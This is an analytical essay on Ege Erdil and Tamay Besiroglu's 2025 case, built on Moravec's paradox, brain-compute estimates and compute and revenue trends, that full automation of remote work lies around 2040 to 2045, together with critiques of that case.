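# Erdil and Besiroglu's argument from Moravec's paradox that AGI is decades away

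## Moravec's paradox and Erdil's 2024 explanation of it

In April 2025 two forecasters of AI progress, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was probably still decades away. They thought AI had learned to reason and write code early because those are the easier parts of human competence. They expected perception, everyday competence and agency (the ability to pursue a goal through many self-chosen actions in an unfamiliar setting) to take much longer. Their argument starts from Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find hard, such as chess, are often easy for computers, while tasks people find effortless, such as seeing and moving, are often hard for computers.

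Both men were then leaving Epoch AI, a nonprofit research organisation that Besiroglu had co-founded in 2022, to start a company with Matthew Barnett, who had already left. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) announced the company, Mechanize, on 17 April and said it aimed to enable "the full automation of the economy". Dyos (2025) reported in *A tech founder is getting skewered online* that Besiroglu and Erdil would stay at Epoch for about another month. Mechanize set out to build simulated workplaces where AI systems could practise long, untidy jobs, so its success depended on AI having the weaknesses that its founders described as forecasters.

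AGI has no fixed definition, and a date for it means little without one. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, an investor in Mechanize, asked Erdil and Besiroglu when they expected a "drop-in remote worker replacement". Erdil said around 2045, meaning AI that can do "literally everything" a person can do remotely. Besiroglu's estimate was about five years, or 20%, sooner. Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, called the milestone full automation of remote work. In an earlier conversation between Erdil and Barnett, the scope was any job that someone could in principle do remotely, whether or not anyone does so now. This is a high bar, since a system that handled nine-tenths of office work would not meet it, but it does not require robots.

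### Moravec's observation

Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, set out the paradox in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He wrote that it was "comparatively easy" to bring computers up to adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, and "difficult or impossible" to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan quotes the sentence in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, an essay for the newsletter AI as Normal Technology.

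Moravec had watched computers do worse at perception and movement than at reasoning. In *The Universal Robot*, he recounted how researchers at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and robot arms to their computers in the early 1970s. The pure reasoning programs performed about as well as college freshmen, while the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed completely. Some two decades later, he estimated that the average computer was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal at narrow reasoning such as chess, and a million times less capable at perception and the control of movement.

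Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Our ancestors' survival depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and large parts of the brain became efficiently organised for both. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. Moravec called deliberate reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought", effective only because a much older, mostly unconscious layer supports it (quoted in Zador, 2019, *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*). People overlook their skill at seeing and moving because everybody has it.

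### The brain as a trained network

In the essay *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, which Epoch AI published on 27 December 2024, Erdil (2024) thought this explanation captured something important but was inadequate. He argued that a skill's age alone cannot make it hard to copy, since basic communication is also old, yet computers exchange data much faster than people can talk. He therefore started with the brain and asked what evolution could have done to it.

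Erdil starts by estimating the brain's computing power. The brain has about 100 billion neurons, joined by about 100 trillion (1e14) synapses. Each synapse fires between 1 and 100 times a second on average, and Erdil counts each firing as roughly one arithmetic operation, or FLOP. That gives 1e14 to 1e16 FLOP per second, in the range of a single H100, the Nvidia chip widely used in AI data centres at the time. A person lives for about a billion seconds before the age of 30, so the "training" of an adult brain comes to between 1e23 and 1e25 FLOP.

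For a fuller treatment, Erdil refers readers to the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020). Carlsmith assumed that neurons fire much less often, about 0.1 to 1 times a second, and allowed up to 100 operations for each signal crossing a synapse. He estimated 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP per second, and thought it more likely than not that 1e15 would be enough. He called the science "very far from settled".

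Human DNA has about 3 billion base pairs, which Erdil puts at 400 MB. At two bits per base pair it is nearer 750 MB, but the difference does not affect his point. The strengths of 1e14 synapses, at one byte each, would fill 100 terabytes, more than a hundred thousand times as much. The part of the genome that varies between people compresses to about 4 MB. DNA therefore cannot specify the brain's connections one by one. It has room for an overall architecture, a learning procedure and some shared instincts, and the rest must be learned within a lifetime. On this view, evolution resembles the engineers who decide how to build and train a neural network, not the training run itself.

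Erdil's arithmetic is sound, but his conclusion is less secure than he suggests. Five years earlier, the neuroscientist Zador had reached nearly the opposite conclusion from the same genomic bottleneck. He argued that most animal behaviour is innate. A colt walks within hours of birth, and deer mice reared by foster mothers of another species still dig burrows like those of their biological parents. The genome encodes such behaviour in compact wiring rules, which need far less space than a list of connections.

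Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, tested the idea on artificial networks. They trained a network to recognise handwritten digits, alongside a much smaller network, the "genome", that generated the first network's connections. With a genome 322 times smaller than the network it produced, the generated network got 94% of digits right before any further training, against about 98% for a fully trained one. So a small genome can pass on a working skill, but it is unclear how far this applies to the brain. The researchers estimate that the human genome is five to six orders of magnitude (factors of ten) too small to specify the cortex's connections individually, and their digit "genome" gave no head start on a related task, recognising clothes.

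If Zador is right, his claim may even support Erdil's ranking of tasks, because an AI system would have to learn from data what a colt inherits. But it would weaken the comparison between training an AI model and raising a child, because the child starts with the results of an enormous evolutionary search that the billion seconds don't include.

Epoch's researchers attribute differences in performance between AI systems and the brain to compute, data and algorithms. By late 2024 the leading AI models used about as much compute as the brain, or more, and trained on far more data than any person takes in. Erdil reasons that if their algorithms were also as good as the brain's, the models would already be superhuman at everything. They were not, so he concludes that the brain must have better algorithms. He suggests that the brain learns from little data partly through sparsity, using its limited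 compute where it matters most.

This inference depends on the estimate of the brain's computing power. Carlsmith thought there was a less than 10% chance that the brain's abilities require more than 1e21 FLOP per second. At that rate, a billion seconds comes to 1e30 FLOP, which is 100,000 times Erdil's upper figure, and the obvious explanation for AI's weaknesses would be that nobody had yet built a large enough model. Erdil's explanation is more likely, given the evidence he cites.

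### Which skills are hard to copy

The brain's advantage cannot be uniform across tasks. Even a mid-sized language model can read 50,000 words in ten seconds and then answer complex questions about them with reasonable accuracy, which no human can do. Erdil therefore asks which abilities run on highly optimised algorithms, and he proposes that an ability does so only if two conditions both hold.

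Natural selection is slow, so it can have thoroughly optimized an ability only if the ability is old. Even a trait as valuable as antibiotic resistance can take hundreds of generations to predominate among bacteria in a laboratory. Being better at the ability must also have made a large difference to survival and reproduction, so that selection for it stayed strong. Seeing and moving meet both conditions. The general reasoning that separates people from chimpanzees is too recent. Communication is old, but being good at it brings little benefit while everyone else is bad at it, so selection for it stayed weak until human culture began to develop rapidly.

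Erdil acknowledges that extra evolutionary time helps only if there was something left to improve, and that evolution might have found a near-optimal design early. He thinks it did not, because current AI does poorly on some of these tasks, though he says this evidence is not decisive. The theory is supposed to explain that poor performance, so the performance can lend only limited support to the premise that there was room to improve.

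The prediction also depends on training data. AI can make up for worse algorithms where it can learn from much more material than a person encounters in a lifetime. Language evolved recently and the internet contains a vast amount of it, so fluent chatbots arrived before autonomous robots.

Erdil also suggests identifying skills that are easy for AI by how much people differ in them, which doesn't require knowing the skills' evolutionary history. Nobody expects genes to make one person's metabolism ten times as efficient as another's, because selection has removed differences of that size, but a tenfold genetic difference in mathematical research output is quite believable. If the best people are much better at a skill than the median person after the same amount of training, evolution has probably not optimised it, and AI should acquire it sooner. Erdil thinks people mistake such skills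 for the hard ones because they judge a task's difficulty by the distance between themselves and the best performers.

Erdil's favourite illustration is chess. In his conversation with Barnett, he estimated that chess programs needed about 100,000 times more computing to go from middling club player to world champion. Human brains vary little in size or energy use, so if some play as though they had 100,000 times the resources of others, evolution never tuned them for chess. Barnett's contrasting example was assembling IKEA furniture, which most people can do but hardly anyone does brilliantly.

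Sport is an obvious problem for the rule. When Erdil's essay appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, the commenter Stuart Buck pointed to Olympic gymnasts and professional basketball players, whose level hardly anyone could reach with any amount of training. Another reader replied that evolution selected for walking and running rather than gymnastics, and that the spread there is small, since the fastest marathon takes about two hours and a random 30-year-old could perhaps walk the distance in nine. That reply is fair, but it compares hours on a road with computing power in chess, which are different scales. A gymnast's balance is also surely as old as walking, so whether a sport counts against the rule depends largely on which skill one takes it to test.

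### What Erdil expected to come early and late

From all this Erdil drew a list of work that AI would partly or fully automate earlier than the rest:

- the abstract reasoning parts of mathematics and science, including AI research, where he saw a lack of good data as the only obstacle, and one that paid experts and synthetic data could probably remove;
- software engineering, which is new, has no direct bearing on survival, and comes with huge stores of public code;
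- novels, music and digital art, wherever the audience does not insist on a human artist;
- substantial parts of senior management, though he expected law and custom to keep people in the posts, with AI making them much more productive.

He put jobs that demand fine perception and dexterity late in the order, such as those of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons. He did not include teachers and pharmacists in this group, even though they mostly work face to face, because in his view their jobs do not require complex sensorimotor skill.

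The jobs Erdil expects to be automated late, such as plumbing and surgery, are all physical. Remote work includes none of them, and two of its largest categories, programming and management, are among the jobs he expects to be automated early. Someone who had read only the December 2024 essay might therefore have expected remote work to be automated quickly. To reach a date like 2045 for its full automation, Erdil and Besiroglu had to argue that office jobs also depend on abilities that evolution has optimised heavily over a long time, especially agency. They made that argument in spring 2025.

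### Narayanan's objection

Narayanan thinks the paradox is neither true nor useful. In January 2026 he pointed out in AI as Normal Technology that nobody had ever tested it. Testing it would mean taking a sample of tasks, rating each one for difficulty to people and to AI, and plotting the results, which would depend on the tasks chosen. Many tasks are easy for both, such as playing tic-tac-toe or measuring the brightness of an image. Many others are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices or deciphering lost scripts. AI researchers mostly ignore both kinds and work on tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other. A sample drawn only from those tasks is bound to show an inverse relation between difficulty for people and difficulty for AI.

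Narayanan also doubts the evolutionary explanation. When Moravec said that reasoning was easy for machines, he was thinking of programs like STRIPS, a planner from the 1970s that worked out how to stack blocks. Such programs did well in closed domains with a full set of rules but failed on real problems, where reasoning requires common sense, which is itself supposedly hard for machines. Reasoning may depend so much on older abilities that there is no separate "abstract" skill for AI to acquire easily. Narayanan adds that computer vision was a standard example of the paradox until deep learning on graphics chips produced a sudden jump in object recognition around 2012. He warns that robotics could improve just as suddenly.

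The complaint about sampling weakens the slogan more than it weakens Erdil's argument. His essay opens with the claim that difficulty for humans "at best weakly correlates" with difficulty for AI, which is a much weaker claim than an inverse relation. Stock prices are not a counterexample either, because he is predicting when AI will match people. People also predict stock prices badly, so the typical person is easy to match. He calls his picture speculative and concedes that it rests on less evidence than one might prefer. He also treats communication as a case that Moravec's version gets wrong, and says that the signal from human differences "doesn't always work well". He wants forecasters to use it alongside other methods, such as extrapolating recent trends.

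Even with those concessions, Erdil has no independent measure of how hard evolution worked on a given skill. He judges this by the skill's age, its likely value for survival and how much people vary in it, and for much of office work those judgments could go either way. Persuading a reluctant colleague might count as an ancient social skill or as a recent commercial one. He also does not answer the point about reasoning and common sense. His early list includes the "abstract reasoning parts" of research, as if they could be separated cleanly from the rest of the job, and he does not estimate how much of the job would be left.

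Vision is an awkward case for both the paradox and Erdil's explanation of it. By Erdil's account, software could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but did not match people at outlining objects in photographs until the 2010s, which is the order the paradox predicts. But a forecaster who applied Erdil's two conditions in 2010 would have had no hint that software was about to match people at this task, because the conditions rank tasks without estimating the years between one and the next.

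## The April 2025 podcast: why agency should take longer than reasoning

Moravec's paradox can put tasks in order, but a forecaster also needs a way to turn that order into years. Erdil and Besiroglu offered one on 17 April 2025, in a three-hour interview with Patel on the Dwarkesh Podcast. Erdil predicted full automation of remote work around 2045, and Besiroglu gave a slightly earlier date, which works out at 2040 or 2041. The episode's title, *AGI is still 30 years away*, only loosely matches their forecasts, since thirty years from then would be 2055. But Erdil had said "maybe 30 years" for almost the same milestone in a March debate about timelines with Barnett on Epoch's own podcast. Erdil's two answers were published within a month of each other and differ by ten years, which gives an idea of how rough both are.

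Patel asked why it should take so long when AI had gone from ChatGPT to reasoning models in about two years. Erdil replied that no existing trend leads to a date for full automation. AI had automated very little of the economy, and extrapolating from that would suggest full automation was centuries away, which he and Besiroglu did not believe. In *You Better Mechanize*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared this to noting how few Covid cases there were in February 2020. If growth is exponential, a small share is a poor guide to timing.

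### Counting unlocks

Besiroglu estimated a date by counting what he called unlocks, broad new capabilities that AI gains after enough scaling and innovation. He counted about three in the past decade. Between 2015 and 2020, AI learned to play complex games such as Go and Dota. It then gained fluent language, followed by abstract reasoning, along with coding and perhaps mathematics. Over the same period, the compute used to train the largest models grew by nine or ten orders of magnitude, so there was one unlock about every three years, or every three orders of magnitude of compute. AI might need three more to do remote work: long-horizon coherence (keeping a long task on track), agency, and an understanding of images, sound and text together that matches a person's.

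At one unlock every three years, three more would take until 2034. A date in the 2040s follows only if unlocks depend on compute and compute growth slows. At three orders of magnitude per unlock, three unlocks need nine orders of magnitude more compute. Besiroglu thought that three or four orders of magnitude were left before data centres, power supply and chip factories took up a sizeable share of world output. That is enough for one unlock by about 2030, and the other five or six would have to come later and more slowly. If training compute grew by a factor of 2.3 a year after 2030, instead of the eight to ten implied by Besiroglu's figures for the past decade, the last unlock would arrive in about 2045.

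Besiroglu measured his nine or ten orders of magnitude both over "the past 10 years" and from AlexNet, the image-recognition network of 2012. Over that longer period, the pace is closer to one unlock every four years. The count of unlocks is also easy to change, because he left out AlexNet's own breakthrough in vision. Adding it makes four unlocks, and also counting reasoning and coding separately makes five. The table gives the orders of magnitude of compute still needed under different counts, assuming the unlocks so far took nine.

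| Unlocks so far | Two remain | Three remain | Five remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 6 | 9 | 15 |
| Four | 4.5 | 6.8 | 11.3 |
| Five | 3.6 | 5.4 | 9 |

If five unlocks have already happened and two remain, the compute Besiroglu expected to be available would be enough, and full automation of remote work could come around 2030. If three have happened and five remain, it might not come this century. Two unlocks could also arrive together. Mowshowitz objected that better algorithms were getting more out of each unit of compute, so a slowdown in hardware need not slow the unlocks as much. Erdil doubted that software progress is independent of hardware, because researchers need compute to test which ideas work.

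Erdil was wary of such counts. He told Barnett that someone in 2010 could also have said that only one or two things were left to figure out. In his view, missing abilities tend to become visible only once AI is good enough at everything else for their absence to hold it back. His example was the common-sense questions posed by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, about what happens when one object is put on top of another and then moved. Models got steadily better at these without the economic change that one might have expected human-level common sense to bring. Erdil therefore assumes by default that more is missing than anyone has listed. This is a fair reason to distrust short lists, but it also means the count can't support 2045 in particular, because a list that can always grow is compatible with any later date.

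### Contests, caves and travel agents

Erdil and Besiroglu thought other people had shorter timelines partly because those people judged AI by tests designed for humans. Companies often hire junior programmers based on how well they solve contest problems, though the job itself involves a huge existing code base and vague instructions. The two skills are correlated in people, but much less so in AI. Besiroglu's example on Patel's podcast was OpenAI's o3-mini-high, which seemed to be the best model at competitive programming but not at helping someone write code, for which programmers preferred Anthropic's Claude. Erdil conceded to Barnett that the best human contestants are not the best engineers either, so the correlation also weakens among people at the very top.

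Patel cited METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which had found that the length of task AI could complete, measured by how long the task takes a person, was doubling about every seven months. If the trend continued to 2030, AI could complete tasks that take a person a month or even a year. Erdil answered that METR has to choose compact tasks with a clear score, such as repairing a model after someone has scrambled part of its internal data. He said that a person who can do that is probably a good researcher, but an AI that can do it may lack "so many other competences" that any ordinary person has. He is right that passing such a test doesn't show that an AI can do the job. But an AI that succeeds at longer and longer tasks is presumably acquiring some of those competences, and he did not explain why the trend should stop before it had acquired enough of them.

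The best evidence for a gap between knowledge and agency came from Claude's attempt to play *Pokémon Red* in early 2025. Claude had no special training for the game and got stuck for 48 hours in a cave called Mount Moon. The internet is full of guides to the game, and Erdil thought that a player stuck at the same spot could ask Claude for help and get a fairly decent answer. Patel suggested that Claude only had to connect what it knew to what it did. "Yeah, but is that easy?" Erdil replied. He had told Barnett that models which go through the wrong door in such games often conclude that the game is broken, rather than that they have made a mistake. Barnett had seen something similar with Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, which would keep returning to the same pages because it could not work out which button led to the next one.

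Two days in Mount Moon is a long time, so the failure there could be one of memory more than of agency. Erdil had a shorter example, from a set of puzzles by Colin Fraser, who writes about the limitations of language models. In one puzzle, a model can open numbered files, at a dollar each, to find the one that contains a password. The instructions state that if any file is empty, so are all the files with lower numbers. The password must therefore be in the last file, but even reasoning models opened files at random. In another version, there are ten files, a password worth three dollars, and no clue. The models usually played, although the sensible choice was not to. These tasks take only a few steps, so Erdil concluded that agency and long-horizon coherence are separate deficits. Barnett agreed but expected models to solve this whole class of puzzle within a few years.

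Patel offered StarCraft, a strategy game that AI had already learned to win, as an example of AI showing agency over a meaningful stretch of time. Erdil agreed that StarCraft, like chess, takes some agency, but only in one narrow world with fixed rules. He thought a program that plans well in one game has not mastered agency in general, just as a program that reacts well to one video feed has not mastered vision.

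Erdil's other example was the travel agent. He said that booking flights and hotels takes up a small fraction of a travel agent's working time, though people suppose it is the whole job, so an AI that could do it would not automate the job. Patel objected that the rest of what people do on a computer consists of things like booking a flight. Erdil replied that everything a person does likewise consists of moving parts of the body, and that the difficulty is in putting the movements together.

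Travel agents were a poor example because, as Mowshowitz pointed out, technology had already eliminated much of the profession. He also asked whether AI's abilities at different parts of a job aren't highly correlated. If AI does nine-tenths of the work, an employer can keep one person in ten to do the rest. This is a good argument about employment, but it doesn't affect Erdil's forecast, which requires AI to do the last tenth as well.

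### Patel's first objection: agency may need only a little more training

Patel borrowed the word "unhobbling" from the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner to describe removing an artificial limit on an already capable model. Turning a model trained on internet text into ChatGPT took perhaps 1% more compute, and reasoning also needed only a small fraction of total training compute. Patel asked why training models to use a computer for long tasks shouldn't take just as little compute.

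Besiroglu replied that reasoning looks easy only because its prerequisites were already in place. In 2015 it would have looked insurmountable, because someone would first have had to train a model using tens of thousands of chips and tens of trillions of tokens (fragments of text), then make it fast enough to practise reasoning in a reasonable time. Agency might also look simple in hindsight, after years of similar groundwork.

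Patel answered that the groundwork now exists, since developers in 2025 had language models and proven methods of training them further, while in 2015 they had nothing to start from. Erdil said that people could have thought the same about AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned Go and chess without human examples. The approach did not work very well when researchers tried it on mathematics and other domains.

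The AlphaZero comparison shows that a promising base can disappoint, but language models are a much broader base than a board-game program. Erdil had also conceded to Barnett in March that it was more than 80% likely that a trillion tokens of the right data, records of models making and carrying out plans, could easily be enough to fix the agency of existing models. No such data existed, and nobody knew how much it would cost to make. If he is right, a shortage of training data is holding agency back, and fixing it does not require a new kind of AI. Patel was saying something close to this, and Mechanize's business plan was to make that data.

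Besiroglu's timing is also puzzling. He spoke offhandedly of looking back at the solution to agency "in five years or three years time or whatever". Mowshowitz seized on the remark and asked what would happen once a truly competent agent was combined with everything AI could already do. By Besiroglu's count, coherence and multimodal understanding might still be missing. Erdil instead guessed that another unlock would come before 2030, but that it would probably not be agency.

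### Patel's second objection: long-term planning is recent

Patel's other objection was that Moravec's paradox supports the opposite conclusion. An animal will not book a flight either, he said. He argued that making a long-term plan and carrying it out in a strange environment separates people from other animals, so the ability must have evolved recently and AI should pick it up quickly.

Erdil denied that the ability to pursue long-term goals is recent. Animals already have it, he said, and an AI with the competences of animals "might just already get you to AGI". He argued that humans pulled ahead because language and culture let each generation learn from others instead of from its own experience alone. Patel imagined moving a lion to the Sahara and telling it to hunt lizards. Erdil replied that a human who had never seen the relevant training data would do only slightly better.

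Research on apes supports what he said about culture. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* describes an experiment by Herrmann and colleagues in which chimpanzees and children aged two and a half did about equally well on physical problems. The children did far better on social problems, which draw on the kind of ability that lets them learn from others.

It is harder to show that animals plan. In *Planning abilities of wild chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes troglodytes) in tool-using contexts*, Musgrave, Koni and colleagues (2023) studied about 25 hours of video of chimpanzees gathering termites in the Republic of Congo. Adults arrived with 120 of the 143 slender probes they used for fishing, but only 4 of the 21 puncturing sticks, which last for weeks and are often already lying at the nest. This looks like foresight, though critics think learned associations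 between objects and past rewards could explain such behaviour. In an earlier experiment, apes that would need at least eight tools for a future task made fewer than two on average. *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use* notes that two decades of research have produced no consensus on whether animals plan for specific future situations.

Even the favourable evidence concerns short plans. *Wild Orangutan Males Plan and Communicate Their Travel Direction* reports planning one day ahead. It also argues that most animals probably manage well without planning, because innate rules and simple learning work nearly as well. But Erdil's theory requires an ability to be both old and strongly selected for. If only a few species plan, evolution has not been perfecting planning for hundreds of millions of years.

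Humans may also be unusually good at remembering the order of steps. In *A test of memory for stimulus sequences in great apes*, five people learned to tell short sequences apart after about 22 trials, while bonobos never remembered them with any precision. Reindl, Seed and colleagues (2025), in *Humans may not have a uniquely enhanced sequence memory*, suspected that such tests were unfair to animals because the order was arbitrary. They gave chimpanzees a version in which the order mattered physically, because a paper towel pushed into a tube stops a treat from falling through only if it goes in first. One chimpanzee learned the task, after 324 trials. Children found the arbitrary version hard until they were 10 or 11, so some of the human advantage may come from culture, as Erdil would expect.

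Erdil's reply therefore succeeds for a modest kind of agency. Animals have long been able to notice that they are in the wrong place and change course, which Claude failed to do in Mount Moon. The reply does not work for planning projects that last weeks, which are common in office jobs. Some animals do work for weeks on end, as beavers do on a dam, but the studies of apes show flexible planning of about a day at most. Erdil's own essay of December 2024 also counts against him, because in it he described perception and movement as heavily optimised, but not agency. He even put much of senior management on his early list, though managing a company is largely a matter of pursuing goals over a long time. The paradox thus gives some reason to expect basic agency to be hard for AI, but hardly any reason to expect the same of long-horizon coherence. To argue that long-horizon coherence will be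 hard, Erdil and Besiroglu have to rely on the lack of training data and on models' poor performance in 2025.

### Barnett's shorter forecast

Matthew Barnett accepted most of this and still expected change much sooner. In March 2025, he and Erdil compared forecasts for when economic growth would exceed 5% a year for a couple of years in a row. Erdil gave even odds of this happening within about 35 years, and Barnett within 10 to 15. These forecasts can't be compared with the 2045 one, because growth could pass 5% before AI does every remote job, or stay below 5% afterwards. Barnett allowed for the second possibility, as he was only 70% to 80% sure that cheap AI as good as humans at everything would lead to growth above 30%.

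Barnett argued that AI had mastered games, language and reasoning in about ten years, so if three or four domains were left, they might take another 10 to 15. Erdil replied that progress in those three had required compute to grow by nine orders of magnitude, which Barnett called "a very good point". They disagreed more about how far learning carries over from one task to another. Training on text had surprised Barnett by producing models that could follow a long and original conversation, so he expected further gaps to close. Erdil thought that as developers solved one set of puzzles, models kept failing at others that a person would find no harder.

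In November 2023, Erdil estimated that AI able to do any remote job was 40 years away, and by March 2025 he had cut that to 30. Barnett also asked him why he did not "update all the way" at once if every revision shortened his forecast. Erdil answered that he had not revised it often enough to show a bias. He admitted that he had been too pessimistic about mathematics and AI companies' revenue, and he thought his mistake about revenue was the more informative one.

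Erdil was also quite uncertain about his median forecast. He gave about a 15% chance that AI would match the human brain by the end of the decade. He thought this was more likely to happen in the next five years than in any later five-year period, because that was when compute would be growing fastest. For later years, he had no trend to extend, so he relied on a broad guess about how hard the problem might have been for evolution, which allows for very late dates. Barnett's forecast timeline was less than half as long, but he agreed that the chances were highest in the near future.

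### What would change their minds

Patel asked what would persuade them that the last unlock had arrived. Besiroglu's main test was whether an AI could finish a video game from Steam, the online game store, that was new enough that the model had seen no guides or earlier versions of it. This test is well chosen because it removes the walkthroughs that Claude had for *Pokémon*, and because most games are not very hard for a person. Erdil thought AI was still very far from passing it. Mowshowitz thought it was not that far off, at least for turn-based games. Erdil had similarly told Barnett that a model becoming good at unfamiliar *Pokémon* games would shift his view more than revenue growth would.

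Besiroglu's other test was revenue. He gave OpenAI perhaps a 40% chance of reaching $100 billion and said that reaching it would not change his view much, but that $500 billion would. Erdil expected the company to take in about $12 billion in 2025, so $500 billion would mean roughly fortyfold growth. Revenue is harder to game than a benchmark, but it measures agency only indirectly, since, as Erdil remarked, people also pay trillions of dollars for oil.

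Patel asked about booking a flight, which was not on the list, and how much it would matter if AI could do that by the end of 2026. Erdil said that AI would probably be able to do it by the end of 2025, and that nobody has a job that consists of booking flights.

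## The April 2025 essay: how the argument leads to a date around 2045

Nine days after the podcast, Epoch AI published *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, in which Erdil explained the two calculations that led him to a timeline of 20 years. The first estimates when the world will have enough chips to match its brains. The second extends the growth of Nvidia's revenue until it equals the pay for all remote work. Moravec's paradox is a premise of the first but has little to do with the second.

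### Chips against brains

Erdil thinks AI soon becomes far faster and cheaper than people only at tasks that brains are bad at, though many people assume this happens with any task AI can do. He estimates that computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about 1,000 times faster at translation, and less than 10 times faster at the work of Deep Research, an OpenAI agent that searches the web and writes reports. If the pattern continues, AI will have hardly any advantage left by the time it learns the last parts of remote work.

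Three tasks are weak evidence of a trend, and these differ in age as well as in kind. Engineers have had decades to speed up arithmetic, while Deep Research was a few months old. New abilities also get cheaper quickly. On Patel's podcast, Besiroglu estimated that running costs fell maybe a hundredfold from the original GPT-4 to GPT-4o for the same capability. Erdil claims only that AI will have no large advantage at first, and that period could be short.

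He concludes from this that automating all remote work will initially take at least as much inference compute (computing power for running trained models) as the brains of the people who now do it. He adds that AI needs more data than people do to learn the same thing. One reader objected that this affects the compute needed to train a model, not to run it, which seems right.

Erdil assumes that a human brain performs 1e15 FLOP per second, the middle of the range in his 2024 essay, so eight billion brains perform nearly 1e25. If chips keep improving at the current rate, a dollar will buy about 3e20 FLOP in 20 years. If the world then spends $10 trillion a year on data centres, which he calls a generous assumption, it will get 3e33 FLOP a year. Spread over the roughly 3e7 seconds in a year, that is 1e26 FLOP per second, ten times the total for all human brains. At the end of 2024, all of Nvidia's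 data-centre chips together could perform about 4e21 FLOP per second, roughly 1/2,500 of the total for all human brains.

The tenfold margin adds about five years to the date. Steady growth from 4e21 to 1e26 over 20 years means multiplying by about 1.66 a year, and at that rate chips match brains in 2040. The total for brains also includes everyone, even children and farmers, although the premise concerns only people in remote jobs. The table shows when chips would catch up under other assumptions. The third column assumes that one person in ten has a job that could be remote. The last also assumes that these people work about 40 of the week's 168 hours, while a chip can run for all 168.

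| FLOP per second per brain | Everyone | One person in ten | One in ten, working hours only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1e14 | 2035 | 2031 | 2028 |
| 1e15 | 2040 | 2035 | 2033 |
| 1e16 | 2045 | 2040 | 2037 |

Growth has also been faster than this path so far. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), Nvidia had sold over 13 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, or about 1.3e22 FLOP per second, three times the total a year earlier. The total can't triple every year for long. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* puts AI capital spending at nearly $1 trillion a year, so spending can grow only about tenfold more before it reaches Erdil's generous $10 trillion. But if much of the growth comes early, chips will catch up sooner than the table suggests.

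A larger problem is that the calculation dates a different event from Erdil's milestone. The milestone concerns what AI can do, so one working system would meet it, and that system might run on a single H100 if his figure for the brain is right. AI would need enough chips to replace hundreds of millions of people before its work could overtake human work in economic importance, which is how Erdil describes the crossing point. AI could reach the milestone years before that many chips exist.

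Erdil (2025) had given a different estimate for the ability itself seven weeks earlier, in *What AI can currently do is not the story*. He again reasoned that AI lacked only a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. Evolution found one using less than 1e45 FLOP, a limit he takes from thermodynamics, while people had so far used between 1e26 and 1e30 FLOP on AI. If the search is equally likely to succeed at any order of magnitude in between, and cumulative compute grows a thousandfold by 2030, the chance of success by then is about three in fifteen, or 20%. Erdil halved this to 10% to account for doubts about the model, then said the true chance should be significantly higher because extra compute can make up for a worse algorithm.

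That method does date the right event. If growth continues after 2030 at the rate used for the table, the method gives even odds around 2050 at the earliest, before allowing for worse algorithms. But the result depends heavily on the upper limit, and nobody knows whether the search needs anything like 1e45 FLOP.

### Copies, and what a chip earns

Erdil raised a counterargument to his own calculation. A company can train an AI worker once and run any number of copies, and it would copy the best workers rather than average ones. He accepted that this should make AI more productive than people per FLOP in the long run. But he answered that AI already had these advantages in 2025 and they did not show in its revenue. The industry had a few million H100-equivalents and took in a few tens of billions of dollars a year, or about $10,000 per chip, which is close to world output per person. He said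 revenue per chip had not grown since ChatGPT, despite much better models, and that he wouldn't be surprised if it fell by 2030.

He was right about 2025. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $6.5 billion at the start of that year and $30 billion at the end. Their computing capacity grew from about 600,000 to 2.9 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) and the documentation. Revenue per H100-equivalent therefore fell from roughly $10,900 to $10,200. OpenAI's figure fell from about $14,000 to $12,000, while Anthropic's rose from about $4,800 to $7,600.

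In 2026 Anthropic's revenue grew much faster than its spending on compute, while OpenAI's revenue and compute budget grew at about the same rate. Anthropic took in $4.5 billion in 2025 and spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing, or about 66 cents of revenue per dollar of compute. Its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, as Dina (2026) reported in *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports*. It spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure that quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, so its revenue per dollar rose to about $1.70. OpenAI's annualised revenue in August was about 80% of the year's compute budget in both 2025 and 2026. Chip rents rose during 2026, so Anthropic's revenue per chip probably grew at least as much as its revenue per dollar of compute.

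Revenue per chip may also be a poor measure of how useful AI is. One reader pointed out that where companies compete to rent out computing power, its price stays near its cost, and customers keep most of the benefit. Revenue per chip could then stay flat while AI became much more useful. The Dwarkesh Podcast's *Why compute might get 10x more expensive* argues that this won't last. If an H100 could run an AI software engineer as good as a human, it should rent for over $250,000 a year at current pay, 15 times the market price in 2026. Ten million such engineers would presumably lower the price of engineering, though the podcast treats even that as uncertain.

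### Extending Nvidia's revenue

Erdil's other calculation extends the trend in Nvidia's revenue to a threshold based on worldwide wages for jobs that people could do from home. He chose Nvidia because it publishes quarterly accounts and sells to almost everyone who builds AI. In the United States, labour receives about 60% of output, and jobs that could be done from home account for 46% of wages, or $7.4 trillion a year. The country produces about a quarter of world output, so multiplying by four gives about $30 trillion. Erdil lowered this to $20 trillion because other countries have fewer such jobs.

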